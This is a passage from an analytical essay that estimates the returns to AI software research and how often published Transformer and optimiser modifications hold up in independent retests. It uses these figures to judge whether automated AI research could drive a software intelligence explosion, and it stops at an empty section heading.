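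Nobody has a comparable list of possible changes to a training recipe, or an independent estimate of how many of them work, so the missing failures don't show that few improvements remain. They do weaken the claim that the remaining improvements take little compute to find, because a forecaster who uses an inflated hit rate and inflated gains will underestimate the compute needed for each real improvement. Estimating the supply itself would require other evidence, such as how quickly the hit rate falls as researchers use up the available ideas.

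## The view that failures are already counted in research effort

Economists who study innovation can estimate how quickly ideas run out without counting ideas. They compare how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. A failed experiment uses salaries and equipment just as a successful one does, so a full measure of effort already includes it. Forecasters who use this method can argue that the missing failures don't bias their estimates, because they don't rely on a list of successes.

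Eth and Davidson (2025) applied the method to AI software for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They thought a software-driven takeoff was "at least decently likely" once AI systems could do all AI research, unless people stepped in to prevent it, but they were not confident.

### The returns to software research

The method starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

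$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the level of the technology, $I$ is the current research input and $\theta$ is a constant. The left side is the technology's growth rate. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers can work side by side. It equals 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's progress, and it is lower if they get in one another's way, for instance by testing the same bad idea.

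The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$. If $A$ and $I$ both grow at steady rates, $g_A$ and $g_I$, then the right side of the equation has to stay constant. That requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_I$, so

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

A forecaster can therefore estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and effort every 12.6 months, $r$ is 12.6/9, or 1.4.

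Eth and Davidson define $r$ as the number of times software efficiency $S$ doubles when cumulative research $n$ doubles once, so $S$ is proportional to $n^r$. The two definitions agree if research effort grows exponentially. They also agree if $\lambda$ is 1, in which case $r$ is $1/\beta$.

### Why the level of the hit rate drops out

Suppose that every trial takes the same effort, so that $n$ can stand for the number of trials. Taking logarithms of $S = kn^r$, where $k$ is a constant, gives

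$$\ln S = \ln k + r \ln n$$

After $n$ trials, one more raises $\ln S$ by about $r/n$. With $r$ at 1.2, the thousandth trial improves software by 0.12% on average, and the two-thousandth by 0.06%.

That average combines many failures with a few wins. If $h$ is the hit rate and $w$ is the logarithm of a typical win's compute-equivalent gain, then a trial adds $hw$ on average. Setting $hw$ equal to $r/n$ gives

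$$r = n h w$$

For wins of 1.25x, $w$ is about 0.22. With $r$ at 1.2, the hit rate is about 0.54% after 1,000 trials and 0.27% after 2,000. The second thousand trials produce about 3.7 wins, as do the next two thousand.

Suppose a forecaster discovers that the true number of trials was always ten times what the record suggested. The hit rate is then 0.054% after 10,000 trials rather than 0.54% after 1,000, and each win has taken ten times as many trials as it seemed to. But $r$ is still 1.2, because $n$ rose tenfold and the hit rate at each stage of progress fell tenfold. Doubling the research done so far still yields 3.7 wins. The field was running the extra trials all along, so its past rate of progress already reflects them.

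The value of $r$ does depend on how fast the yield per trial falls. If $r$ is constant, the yield halves whenever the number of trials doubles. If the yield fell to a third instead, one doubling would lower $r$ from 1.2 to 0.8. A forecaster can therefore infer little from a single measurement of the hit rate without also knowing the number of trials so far or an earlier hit rate.

### Why r = 1 divides acceleration from slowdown

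If software becomes twice as efficient during a software-driven takeoff, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so trials arrive at a rate proportional to $S$. The growth rate of software is $r$ times the growth rate of $n$, which makes it proportional to $S/n$. Since $n$ is proportional to $S^{1/r}$, the growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{1-1/r}$. Each doubling of software multiplies it by

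$$2^{\,1-1/r}$$

When $r$ is 1.2, this is about 1.12, so progress speeds up. When $r$ is 0.8, it is about 0.84, so progress slows down. When $r$ is exactly 1, software doubles at a constant pace.

Each doubling of software doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last. That factor is 1.78 when $r$ is 1.2 and 2.38 when $r$ is 0.8. Progress accelerates if the research needed grows by less than a factor of two each time.

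Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. In one version, successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 papers, which the growing workforce writes in 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so it takes three-quarters as long. This toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though they expect physical limits to stop a real takeoff well before efficiency becomes infinite. By their definition, $r$ is about 0.63 in the slowing version and 1.71 in the accelerating one.

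An $r$ below 1 can still bring a burst of fast progress. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Crowding among researchers weakens the acceleration but leaves the threshold at $r = 1$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by only 1.06, compared with 1.12 without crowding.

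### Published estimates of r

Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu's group, estimated $r$ for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson collected the results. The table also includes Eth and Davidson's own rough figure for algorithms in general and, for comparison, Erdil and colleagues' estimates for productivity in the US economy.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 to 0.32 |
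| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's language models. Its 5th to 95th percentile range for $r$ is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a slowdown or a strong acceleration. Eth and Davidson also mention a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI suggesting that $r$ is at least as high for language models.

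Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement. Developers also improve models after the main training run, and these gains multiply with gains in training. The AI company Anthropic informally estimated each at roughly 3 times a year. Because the two rates are equal, counting both could double $r$. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This led Eth and Davidson to a range of about 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because past software progress relied on a growing supply of chips. With every doubling of software, the growth rate would halve if $r$ were 0.5 and rise by 41% if $r$ were 2.

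The estimates of $r$ all come from past data, but $r$ must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far away. They estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs were already close to $10^{26}$ in early 2025. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, training would take about a hundred times less computation, which amounts to between six and seven doublings of efficiency. This argument rests on what brains can do rather than on the growth data, since the same past value of $r$ would also fit a field whose ideas run out after one more doubling.

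### What head counts miss

The claim that research effort includes the failures holds only if forecasters measure effort well, and they usually measure it by counting people. For image recognition, Epoch AI counted authors who had published papers touching on both computer vision and deep learning. This count covers an author's failures only indirectly, and only if the number of trials per author stays the same.

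The estimate would be right if every author ran ten unpublished trials for each published one every year, but it goes wrong if the ratio changes. With efficiency doubling every 9 months, an $r$ of 1.4 implies that effort doubled about every 12.6 months. If trials per author also doubled every two years, total trials would have doubled every 8.3 months, and $r$ per trial would be 0.92. The hidden failures would then have raised the estimate from below 1 to above 1. An increase in secrecy would have a similar effect, because a company's researchers drop out of the count when they stop publishing.

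The estimate of $r$ also depends on whom you count. Erdil and colleagues note that a study of chess programs could count either the people working on the leading engines or everyone working on game-playing programs worldwide. In a new field, the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in effort means a lower $r$.

The growth-ratio method would give a number even if research effort had no effect on the technology, since any two steady growth rates have a ratio. For US productivity from 1948 to 2014, the method gives 1.41% a year divided by 5.15%, or about 0.27. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the same data, they found only weak evidence that the measured research input affects productivity, and they could not reject $\lambda = 0$, which would mean it has no effect ($p = 0.13$). Productivity and research had risen so closely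 together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three independent observations for telling $\lambda$ and $\beta$ apart. They had far less data for most kinds of software.

### Compute and data as uncounted effort

Head counts also leave out the computing power that experiments use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Studies of Chinese companies and of an openly documented family of models found similar proportions. Many of these experiments will have succeeded, but most of the compute went to runs that outsiders cannot count.

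Cunningham and colleagues try to include this effort by averaging the growth rates of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants, weighting each by its share of spending. They reason that a company trying to keep its costs down will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. This method counts failures in full because the budget includes the money spent on failed runs.

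The correction can be large. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that training efficiency triples every year, as the eight-month halving time implies, and that staff only double. Counting only staff then gives an $r$ of about 1.6. If salaries are a third of research costs and compute is the rest, and if experimental compute grew as fast as the chip stock, $r$ falls to about 1.07.

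Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so effort triples however the two are weighted, and $r$ comes out at 1. They had no figures for what laboratories spend on running AI assistants and left that input out. That input may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. The ratio is also valid only if effort and efficiency both grow steadily, and growth this sudden breaks that condition.

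Spending on training data is almost as poorly known. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. If they are right, part of the measured improvement came from buying or filtering data, and an estimate that omits this spending will attribute the improvement to other research and overstate $r$.

### Selection in the efficiency series

Efficiency figures come from published models, so they are also subject to selection. This matters less than it would in a count of ideas, because software efficiency should measure the best recipe available, and abandoned recipes don't affect its performance. The estimate is still biased if luck inflates the gains or if the selection changes over time. If luck made up a fifth of the measured growth in log efficiency and the estimated $r$ were 1.2, the true value would be 0.96.

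A bigger problem is that nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers measure how much more capable models have become, subtract what extra training compute explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can mislead. In the usual model, capability $C$ is efficiency times training compute, $C = A \cdot T$, so dividing capability by compute gives $A$. Suppose instead that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them:

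$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

If algorithms are already ahead of the available compute, dividing $C$ by $T$ gives $T$. The supposed measure of algorithmic progress would then rise only as companies bought more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, but Gundlach and colleagues' finding that past progress favoured large training runs gives it some support. They also suggest how this might be avoided. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and with a fixed stock of chips they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

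Published rates of progress differ so much that the choice of rate alone can decide the answer. Among those that Cunningham and colleagues list, the lowest is 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining (the main training run) at small scale, and the highest is 10-fold a year, for all stages of development together. If research effort triples each year, these rates give $r$ values of 0.37 and 2.1.

### Whether current feedback sustains itself

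Even an accurate $r$ doesn't show whether progress is accelerating now. The dividing line at 1 assumes that AI systems do all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. They ask whether today's feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, which requires

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1$$

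Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI benchmarks. $\varepsilon_C$ is the number of index points gained for each unit increase in the logarithm of software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues put $\varepsilon_C$ at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They based this on the effect of training compute, assuming that better software and more compute raise capability in the same way. If $r$ is 1, $\varepsilon_R$ has to exceed about 0.15, so each index point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

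They then estimated how much each point now adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI sped engineers up. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but research effort would need to double.

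The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and making people faster speeds up only part of the research, because experiments still need compute. But the shortfall also depends on $r$. If $r$ were above about 1.8, which is within Eth and Davidson's range even after they lower it for fixed hardware, feedback of 9% a point would already sustain itself.

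The paper also calculates $\varepsilon_R$ from how much AI labour adds to research. If research effort depends on both the number and the quality of AI assistants, $\varepsilon_R$ is the share of research spending used to run them, multiplied by the value of a more capable assistant relative to more copies of the same one. Estimates of that relative value range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, laboratories would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI assistants to reach the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the current share, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows that it can change quickly.

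An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is growing. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also treats all algorithms as one stock that AI systems improve together. They may be much better at improving some parts of the training recipe, probably those where results are easy to check. Suppose that training has two steps, each using half of the compute, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. They could then at most halve the total compute. Their trials would succeed often at first, but the gain per trial would then fall much faster than it did for human researchers, who worked on both steps. An $r$ estimated from the human record would therefore be too high for AI systems,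 and a forecaster could detect this only by tracking how quickly the systems' own success rate and gains decline.

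## How often published modifications work when retested

Outsiders cannot count the laboratories' failed experiments, but with enough compute they can reimplement published improvements in one codebase and test how many still help. Several groups have done this since 2019. The share of ideas that worked ranges from none to more than half, largely because the groups defined success differently.

### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

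Narang and colleagues, the Google team that measured the noise floor of 0.005, asked why so few published changes to the Transformer had come into wide use. They reimplemented each change and compared it with their 223-million-parameter baseline. They kept the training text and nearly all the settings the same, and gave most variants about as many parameters or arithmetic operations as the baseline. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on three tasks (language understanding, summarising and answering questions). They also trained a new copy of each model from scratch to translate English into German.

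"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" (Narang et al., 2021) found that most of the changes it tested did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the exceptions were minor (a new activation function, for example), made the model bigger or slower, or came from the codebase the team used for its tests.

Narang and colleagues did not calculate a hit rate, but their results are enough to work one out. The baseline finished with a loss of 1.838. Of the 51 variants, 15 (29%) finished lower, and 8 (16%) finished lower by more than 0.02, which is four times the noise floor. Five of those eight are gated linear units with different activation functions, which is arguably one idea. The other three, the mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer and product key memory, all hold two to five times as many parameters as the baseline and use only some of them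 for each token. If each group counts as one idea, there are two successes instead of eight. The total number of ideas tested is also below 51, because the variants include seven versions of one design, the Synthesizer.

The same experiments give a much higher success rate if success means beating the baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, which 28 of the 51 variants (55%) did. The baseline's score was probably low by chance, since the team's two deeper models and two shallower ones all appeared to improve on it. Narang and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary by chance.

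A weaker baseline also raises the number of modifications that appear to work. The team repeated the experiments with a baseline that learned a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, instead of encoding the distance between words. Of 54 variants, 18 (33%) finished with a lower loss than this baseline, and 12 (22%) beat it by more than 0.02. Three of those 12 were ways of encoding distance, which the stronger baseline already did.

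Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for the low success rate:

1. Their codebase was too unusual for most changes to work in it. They thought this unlikely, because a co-author of the original Transformer paper had created it and researchers had achieved state-of-the-art results with it.
2. Their tasks differed from those on which the inventors had tested the changes. They replied that their tasks covered most of the Transformer's common uses in language processing.
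3. The fixed settings put the changes at a disadvantage. They replied that, even so, at least a few changes should have happened to suit those settings.
4. Their versions of the changes contained mistakes. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.
5. Changes to the Transformer often fail to transfer to other codebases and tasks.

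"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" concludes that failure to transfer is a plausible explanation for its results, but its case against the other explanations is uneven. Half of the inventors the team asked to review its implementations did not reply. The fixed settings came from T5, an earlier Google model that closely resembles the baseline, so they probably favoured the baseline. If ideas from the team's own codebase did better than ideas from elsewhere, implementation details matter, which makes it harder to rule out the codebase as a cause.

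The team tested the effect of tuning on only one design, the Universal Transformer, which never matched the baseline. Two of the 25 configurations helped. Both cut the number of times the model reapplied its single layer from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, which moved it away from its inventors' idea. Still, they lowered the loss by up to 0.135. Most of the variants that failed had trailed the baseline by less than that, so similar tuning might have made some of them succeed.

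### Nineteen later changes at a larger scale

Most models now used for such comparisons have more than 223 million parameters. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, therefore ran a retest at Tencent on models of 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, with a mostly newer set of changes. They trained every model on about 23 billion tokens with identical settings. They measured success by average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, because a change can damage a model while barely affecting its training loss. For example, sigmoid attention replaces softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1. The model with this change had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 32%, against 48% for the baseline.

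To measure the noise floor, Zhao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline three times with different seeds. Its average accuracy was 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They then expressed each result as a number of standard deviations from the baseline,

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}}$$

where $x$ is the accuracy of the changed model. They describe the study as a test of 20 modifications, but one of the 20 is the baseline itself, so the denominator is 19. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between.

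Six of the 19 changes appeared to work, but that count is too high because testing many changes makes it likely that some will pass by luck. If all 19 were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 62% of the time. Zhao and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a change passed only if luck alone would produce a result that good less than about 0.26% of the time. Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed. The team then trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters with three different seeds, and training broke down every time.

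| Test of success | Changes that pass | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than two standard deviations above the baseline at 1.2B | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| The same, corrected for 19 tests | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| Passes the corrected test at 1.2B and trains stably at 3B | 1 of 19 | 5% |

By the strictest standard, even 5% may be too high. Zhao and colleagues calculated these probabilities as if they knew the noise floor exactly, although they had estimated it from three runs. They also trained Softpick three times and compared its runs with the baseline's, using a test that allows for the uncertainty in both. Luck would produce a gap that large about 0.53% of the time, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.26%, so no modification counts as a success. They argue that a test of a single method does not need the correction. But they chose Softpick for extra runs because it was one of the strongest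 performers, and the correction exists to offset that kind of selection.

The preprint also contradicts itself in two places. Zhao and colleagues write in the main text that each seed changed both the starting parameters and the order of the training text, but in an appendix they write that the order stayed fixed. If it did, the noise between ordinary runs is probably larger than 0.21 points. They also report that sigmoid attention lost 16 points overall, but the losses they list for individual tests, about 42 points on one and 3 to 8 on each of the other eleven, average at most 11. Sigmoid attention clearly failed on either figure, but the close results need independent confirmation.

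### What happened at 3 billion parameters

The results for larger models are more favourable than the 5% suggests. Zhao and colleagues tried 12 of the 19 changes at 3 billion parameters. Three broke down during training, and two that had failed badly at 1.2 billion failed badly again. The other seven had beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion, and all of them beat it again at 3 billion. The table gives their gains in percentage points, along with HybridNorm's.

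| Change | What it does | Gain at 1.2B ($z$) | Gain at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Subtracts the average attention weight from every weight and sets negative results to zero | 0.93 (4.5) | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Rescales the numbers before attention but after the feedforward step | 0.67 (3.2) | Training broke down |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the lists of numbers that attention compares | 0.53 (2.5) | 1.39 |
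| Sandwich Norm | Rescales the numbers both before and after each step | 0.51 (2.5) | 0.99 |
| ReLU² | Replaces the gate with a squared ReLU | 0.49 (2.4) | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Learns to ignore distracting tokens | 0.45 (2.2) | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds QK-Norm and uses a different gate | 0.34 (1.6) | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | 0.23 (1.1) | 1.18 |

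Six of the seven had missed the corrected threshold at the smaller size, and two had fallen short of two standard deviations. One of those two, the combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU, made the largest gain at 3 billion. Counting all seven as successes gives a hit rate of at least 37%, seven times the study's own strictest figure.

Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter baseline only once, so all seven gains depend on the same run. An unlucky baseline would inflate all of them, which makes them weaker evidence than seven gains measured against separate baselines. None of the gains was smaller at 3 billion parameters than at 1.2 billion, either because the changes help more as models grow or because the baseline had a bad run. Bad luck would have to be large to explain the gains entirely, since the smallest is about 4.5 times the noise measured at 1.2 billion parameters, but nobody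 has measured the noise at 3 billion. A run at that size takes about three days on two eight-chip machines, so a few more baseline runs would take little compute compared with the rest of the study.

The small gains at 1.2 billion are harder to interpret. Softmax-Cap limits extreme attention scores, but the study's texts were so short that the limit almost never applied. This made the model an accidental control, nearly identical to the baseline, yet it scored 1.2 standard deviations higher.

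The study also shows how a past success can count as a failure when the baseline improves. GeGLU was one of the clearest wins in the 2021 retest, where the baseline used ReLU. Zhao and colleagues' baseline already uses SwiGLU, a close relative, and GeGLU scored only 0.2 standard deviations above it. GeGLU therefore counts as a failure in 2026, even though it works as well as before. If each success becomes part of the next baseline, the hit rate can fall even when researchers propose ideas of the same quality.

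### Changes to the training procedure

The retests above concern a model's design. Other groups have retested changes to how models learn and found that the result can depend on the length of the test. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested six methods proposed to speed up training. Two skip or postpone part of the network's computation, two pick out the most useful training examples, and two, Lion and Sophia, are optimisers, which are rules for how each training round changes the parameters. The usual optimiser for language models is AdamW.

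Kaddour and colleagues were mainly concerned about the learning rate, which normally falls to almost zero by the end of training. Much of a model's improvement comes during that fall. If a fast method finishes after 10 hours and a researcher compares it with a baseline that is halfway through a 20-hour run, the baseline looks worse than it would have with a schedule planned for 10 hours. Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same training time on one chip (6, 12 or 24 hours), adjusted the learning rate schedule to fit and tuned each method's settings.

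With 24 hours of training, none of the six methods improved the model's performance on later tasks. Layer stacking did help in shorter runs. It trains a shallow model, copies its layers to make a deeper one, and continues training. On a test of following instructions, a model trained this way for 6 hours scored 38.9, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours, the layer-stacked model scored 38.9 and the baseline scored 39.5. A laboratory would therefore have accepted layer stacking if it screened ideas with 6-hour runs and rejected it if it used 24-hour runs. The models had only about 100 to 250 million parameters, so the study provides little evidence about training runs that last for months, except that a gain in a short run may disappear in a longer one.

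*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, September 2025) compared ten optimisers with a carefully tuned AdamW on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The inventors of many such methods had claimed to double training speed. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could also double the speed on a small model, so much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Four of the ten optimisers trained at least 1.2 times as fast as tuned AdamW on models of up to about half a billion parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times, so even those four would miss the 1.2 threshold.

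Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to compare AdamW with eleven alternatives. In short runs of a billion tokens with small batches, six of the eleven beat AdamW. In longer runs with the same small batches, only one, AdEMAMix, did.

Both groups tuned their baselines carefully, but Wen and colleagues found that Muon, one of the newer optimisers, clearly beat MARS, a modified AdamW, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Their hardware ran efficiently only with batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other group did its most thorough tuning with batches of about 100,000 tokens or fewer, where methods that smooth out noise have an advantage. If this explanation is right, both results are correct, and whether Muon is the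 better choice depends on the laboratory's hardware.

### A warning from recommender systems

The lowest rates come from outside language modelling, in research on recommender systems, which predict what films, products or articles a person will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommendation, and could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven when properly tuned. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

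On a dataset from the review site Epinions, a neural recommendation method did worse than suggesting the same popular items to everyone, a baseline its developers had not tried. The method's top five suggestions included the item a user had chosen 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the popular items.

In a longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined 26 papers and could reproduce the setup of 12. Simple or linear methods beat 11 of these, and the remaining one was clearly better on only one dataset. That is one success in 12, or one in 26 if the other 14 papers count as failures, which would be harsh because missing code does not show that an idea is bad. The field had no common set of baselines or datasets, so researchers could choose comparisons that suited them. Language-model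 researchers nearly all start from the same few recipes, which makes such a high failure rate less likely in their field.

Reproducing a result is also easier than transferring it. In *ReproBridge* (2026), an AI model reran code released with papers, and 78% of 1,029 results matched the published numbers. Two AI auditors then separately discarded matches they judged invalid, leaving 72% by one auditor's judgement and 74% by the other's. A gain can pass this check and still vanish in another codebase, so these figures don't measure how often ideas work elsewhere. Failure to reproduce a result can be equally weak evidence about whether the idea works. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) covered 133 results, and its agents failed to run 85 of them. The most common obstacle overall, recorded for 68 results, was a lack of time or computing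 resources for a full rerun.

### Ideas that had already passed one test

Every idea in these retests had already worked for its inventors. The share that works again is therefore an estimate of the fraction of claimed improvements that are real, not the fraction of new ideas that work. The PPV formula gives the first of these fractions.

The auditors also chose which published ideas to test. Zhao and colleagues required each idea to have public code or enough detail to rebuild it, and at least one published test on a model with half a billion parameters or more. They wanted examples from every part of the Transformer, and they say their set is neither complete nor random. Narang and colleagues included GeLU and RMS normalisation, which other researchers were already adopting. Well-known, well-documented ideas have probably survived more scrutiny than the average published change, so a random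 sample might do worse.

These retests mostly test whether a change helps when someone adds it to an existing recipe and alters nothing else. That is useful to an engineer who wants a quick improvement, but a forecaster needs to know how many ideas would help after a reasonable effort to make them work, and that number could be considerably larger.

### How a retest can reject a good idea

Making a retest stricter reduces false successes but also makes it miss real ones. Suppose a change truly adds half a percentage point of accuracy, about what QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU² appeared to add at 1.2 billion parameters. With the noise that Zhao and colleagues measured, one run would score more than two standard deviations above the baseline about two times in three, but it would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in four. If eight of the 19 changes had an effect of this size,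 the corrected test would typically find two of them.

Some changes may also work only in models larger than the auditors could test. Zhao and colleagues tested HyperConnections, which lets information pass between layers along several parallel paths. It lowered accuracy by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion, but they say its inventors reported gains at 671 billion. AttnRes, another change to the connections between layers, lowered accuracy by 6 points in the retest, though Zhao and colleagues say its inventors saw gains in a much larger model.

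Zhao and colleagues retested only part of HyperConnections. The original method mixes the parallel paths before and after each step, but they left out the mixing beforehand because their codebase did not give them access to each step's inputs. Their result is good evidence against the simplified version but weak evidence against the original. They also simplified Selective Attention, which still improved accuracy, so a simplified version can still show a real gain.

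Other changes were not tested under the conditions they were designed for. Softmax replacements such as sigmoid attention are partly meant to help with very long texts, but Zhao and colleagues trained all their models on passages of 1,024 tokens, less than two pages. They found that these changes hurt performance on short texts, which might be acceptable in a model designed for long ones.

A missing detail can also change the result of a retest. Semenov and colleagues found that the original version of Muon did worse than AdamW with small batches, but a version that also applied weight decay (a gentle pull of every parameter towards zero) to the whole model was the best of all the methods in the shortest runs. A team that tested only the original would have recorded a failure. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, later trained it with a variant of Muon.

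Stopping runs early is also risky. In the 2021 retest, a design called mixture of softmaxes had a loss of 2.227 after an eighth of its training, worse than the baseline by nine times the noise floor. By the end it had overtaken the baseline, with a loss of 1.821 against 1.838. A laboratory that dropped weak candidates after an eighth of the run would have missed this, though the design ran more than a third slower and so may not have been an improvement per unit of compute.

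### Hit rates inside a laboratory

Private hit rates could be lower than these because an idea that a researcher tries for the first time has not yet passed any test. Assuming that the 32% retest rate is accurate and that inventors detected 80% of the good ideas, the PPV formula implies that about 3% of the original ideas were good if inventors accepted 5% of useless ideas, and about 15% if they accepted 30%. Large laboratories also start from recipes that already include most of the successful published ideas, which can leave a new idea with less to add, as the GeGLU result shows.

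Teams occasionally publish their own failures. The preprint *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) tests six refinements that its authors had thought "obviously good", adding them one after another to a model of 5.5 million parameters. It concludes that two helped and four did harm. But the last refinement lowered the error compared with the version just before it, and looked like a failure only because the model already carried three harmful changes. The success rate is therefore a third or a half, depending on the comparison. The gains were also small and the model tiny, so this example shows how hard it is to count successes but doesn't provide a rate that anyone should apply elsewhere.

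There are equally good reasons to expect a higher success rate in private. A laboratory develops its ideas in the codebase where it will use them, so it avoids most of the transfer problem, and the 2021 retest suggests that this helps. It can adjust the settings for a promising change, repeat close calls and test at the size it will use. It can also justify pursuing 1% gains that a public retest would never detect, because 1% of a very large training run is worth a lot of money.

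Companies may also keep their best ideas secret and publish those that offer little advantage over competitors. If so, published ideas will be worse on average than secret ones, and outside retests will underestimate how often the companies' ideas work. Outsiders cannot retest a secret idea until someone else discovers and publishes it, which may take years.

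## How large the surviving gains are, and whether they add up

Retests show whether a published change still helps, but a forecaster also needs to know how large the surviving gains are and whether they build on one another. A hundred gains of 1% each multiply to a factor of 2.7, which is less than one threefold gain.

### A trend fitted to finished models

Ho and colleagues estimated total progress without measuring most individual ideas. They gathered over 400 language models that researchers had evaluated on standard collections of text, and used the 231 for which they had enough information. They started from a known formula for the loss of a Transformer with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

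$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the lowest loss any model can reach on a given text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress multiplies $N$ and $D$ by factors that grow exponentially with time. If a new recipe matches an old one's loss with half the parameters and half the text, it needs about a quarter of the compute, because compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$.

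Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of this formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The familiar factor of 22,000 comes from extending this trend over 2014 to 2023. They call this extrapolation naive and say they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Over ten years, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a total gain of about 340-fold, and one of 4.5 months would give about 100-million-fold.

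Ho has since become less confident in the estimate. His Epoch AI article *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a recalculation with updated data again put the improvement at about threefold a year, but with a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

### How the choice of run size can bias the trend

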